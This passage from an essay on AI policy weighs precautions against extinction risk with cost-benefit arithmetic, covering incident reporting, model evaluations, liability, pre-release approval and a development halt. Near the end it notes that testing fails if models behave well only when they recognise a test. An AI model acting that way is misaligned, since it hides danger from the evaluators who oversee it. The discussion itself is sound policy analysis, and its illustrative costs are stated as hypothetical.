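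Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough anyway, since most readers are within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. That seems too optimistic, because reaching powerful people is much easier than changing what they do.

Kosonen has a better reply, which is that small efforts add up. If a thousand interceptors each had an independent 1% chance of stopping an asteroid, launching one would probably be useless, but launching them all would almost certainly work. A reader of the summary objected that a donor controls only one gift, so what everybody could do together shouldn't affect the donor's decision. That is fair for a donor, but a government can decide whether to launch all thousand.

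Even a government programme may have only a small effect, though. On Kosonen's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. That reduction is negligible by Buffon's limit but not by Condorcet's, and by the cost-benefit rule it is worth $33.5 billion. If the estimate is roughly right, it would be a mistake to ignore the reduction because the probability is small. The main danger is that someone has made up the 1 in 100,000 figure.

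### What precaution costs

The clearest drawback of slowing AI down is losing the benefits it would have brought. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases. If advanced AI would prevent 100,000 American deaths a year, a year's delay costs $1 trillion, valuing each life at $10 million. The delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to offset that. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large existential risks could be worth taking if AI greatly reduced ordinary mortality, though people who never agreed to take those risks may reasonably disagree.

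Precaution can also concentrate power. Large companies can more easily afford the tests and lawyers that a licensing system requires. A worldwide halt would need inspectors with access to data centres in every country, and whoever directed them would gain great influence. If a small group used that influence to take permanent control, humanity would have lost control of its future without any misaligned AI. The cost-benefit rule does not account for who gains and who loses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments owe people an especially good explanation when a policy burdens some more than others.

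False alarms reduce trust in later warnings. Suppose a pause would cut the risk by 1 percentage point if companies obeyed it, and a needless pause now would lower the chance that they obey the next one from 80% to 60%. The expected risk reduction from the next pause would then fall by 0.2 percentage points, a loss worth $6.7 trillion on the earlier figures, in addition to the direct cost of the needless pause.

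Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds the evidence for this weak. For example, it finds no evidence that fear of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT explains both. A government with only enough staff for one of the two problems would have to neglect the other, but a requirement to report incidents could help with both.

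A precaution does the most harm when it increases the danger it was meant to reduce. If one country stopped its own developers, it might lower the risk from their systems by 1 percentage point. If a less careful rival then took the lead and added 0.8 points, the net reduction would be only 0.2 points. If the rival added 1.2 points, the policy would raise the overall risk, and a larger potential catastrophe would strengthen the case against it.

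### How much each policy has to achieve

Some policies would have to reduce the risk far more than others to be worth their cost. The table uses the loss of $3,350 trillion and made-up costs over ten years. The last three columns show what share of the total risk each policy would have to remove.

| Policy | Cost | Cut in risk needed | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
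| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 1 in 3.35 million | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| Evaluations of new models | $10 billion | 1 in 335,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Strict liability for harm | $100 billion | 1 in 33,500 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Government approval before release | $1 trillion | 1 in 3,350 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| A halt to advanced development | $10 trillion | 1 in 335 | Impossible | 30% | 3% |

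Incident reporting, which Kapoor and Narayanan support, is easy to justify at any of these risk levels if someone reads the reports and acts on them. It would also help with ordinary accidents, so it might be worthwhile even if the existential risk were zero. Much the same is true of evaluations. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips as one way to fund safety research, which would make the companies creating the risk pay for it.

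Liability is less useful against extinction than against smaller disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so it would treat a 0.1% chance of destroying the country as an expected loss of $1 billion. The expected loss to everyone else would be $3.35 trillion. After an extinction, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit either. Liability could still make developers fix the faults that cause lesser accidents, and some of those faults might matter later.

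The case for requiring approval before release depends more on the risk estimate. If the risk is 0.1%, approval would have to remove nearly a third of it to be justified, which is a lot to expect from officials who may know less about a model than its developer does. It also wouldn't cover systems that a company uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

Whether a halt is worth its cost depends mainly on the risk estimate. If the risk is 0.1%, even a halt that eliminated it wouldn't be worth $10 trillion. If the risk is 10%, a halt at that price has to remove only 3% of it, and the main question is then whether governments could enforce the halt without making things worse. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose is therefore fairly easy to justify given their forecast, but much harder to defend as insurance against a remote possibility. Counting people in other countries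 would lower all these requirements, although a worldwide halt would also cost those countries money.

Cheap measures can also show whether an expensive one is necessary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and a dangerous AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the total risk is 1%. If a halt costs $10 trillion and removes half the risk, halting immediately brings an expected benefit of $16.75 trillion, or a net gain of $6.75 trillion. If perfect tests could reveal the danger in time, the government would have only a 10% chance of needing to halt, and the expected net gain would rise to $15.75 trillion.

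Real tests would sometimes miss the danger. If they never raised a false alarm, waiting for their results would be better than halting immediately as long as they had at least a 43% chance of detecting a dangerous system before it did serious harm. That chance would be lower if models behaved well only when they recognised a test, or if developers moved too fast for anyone to act on the results.
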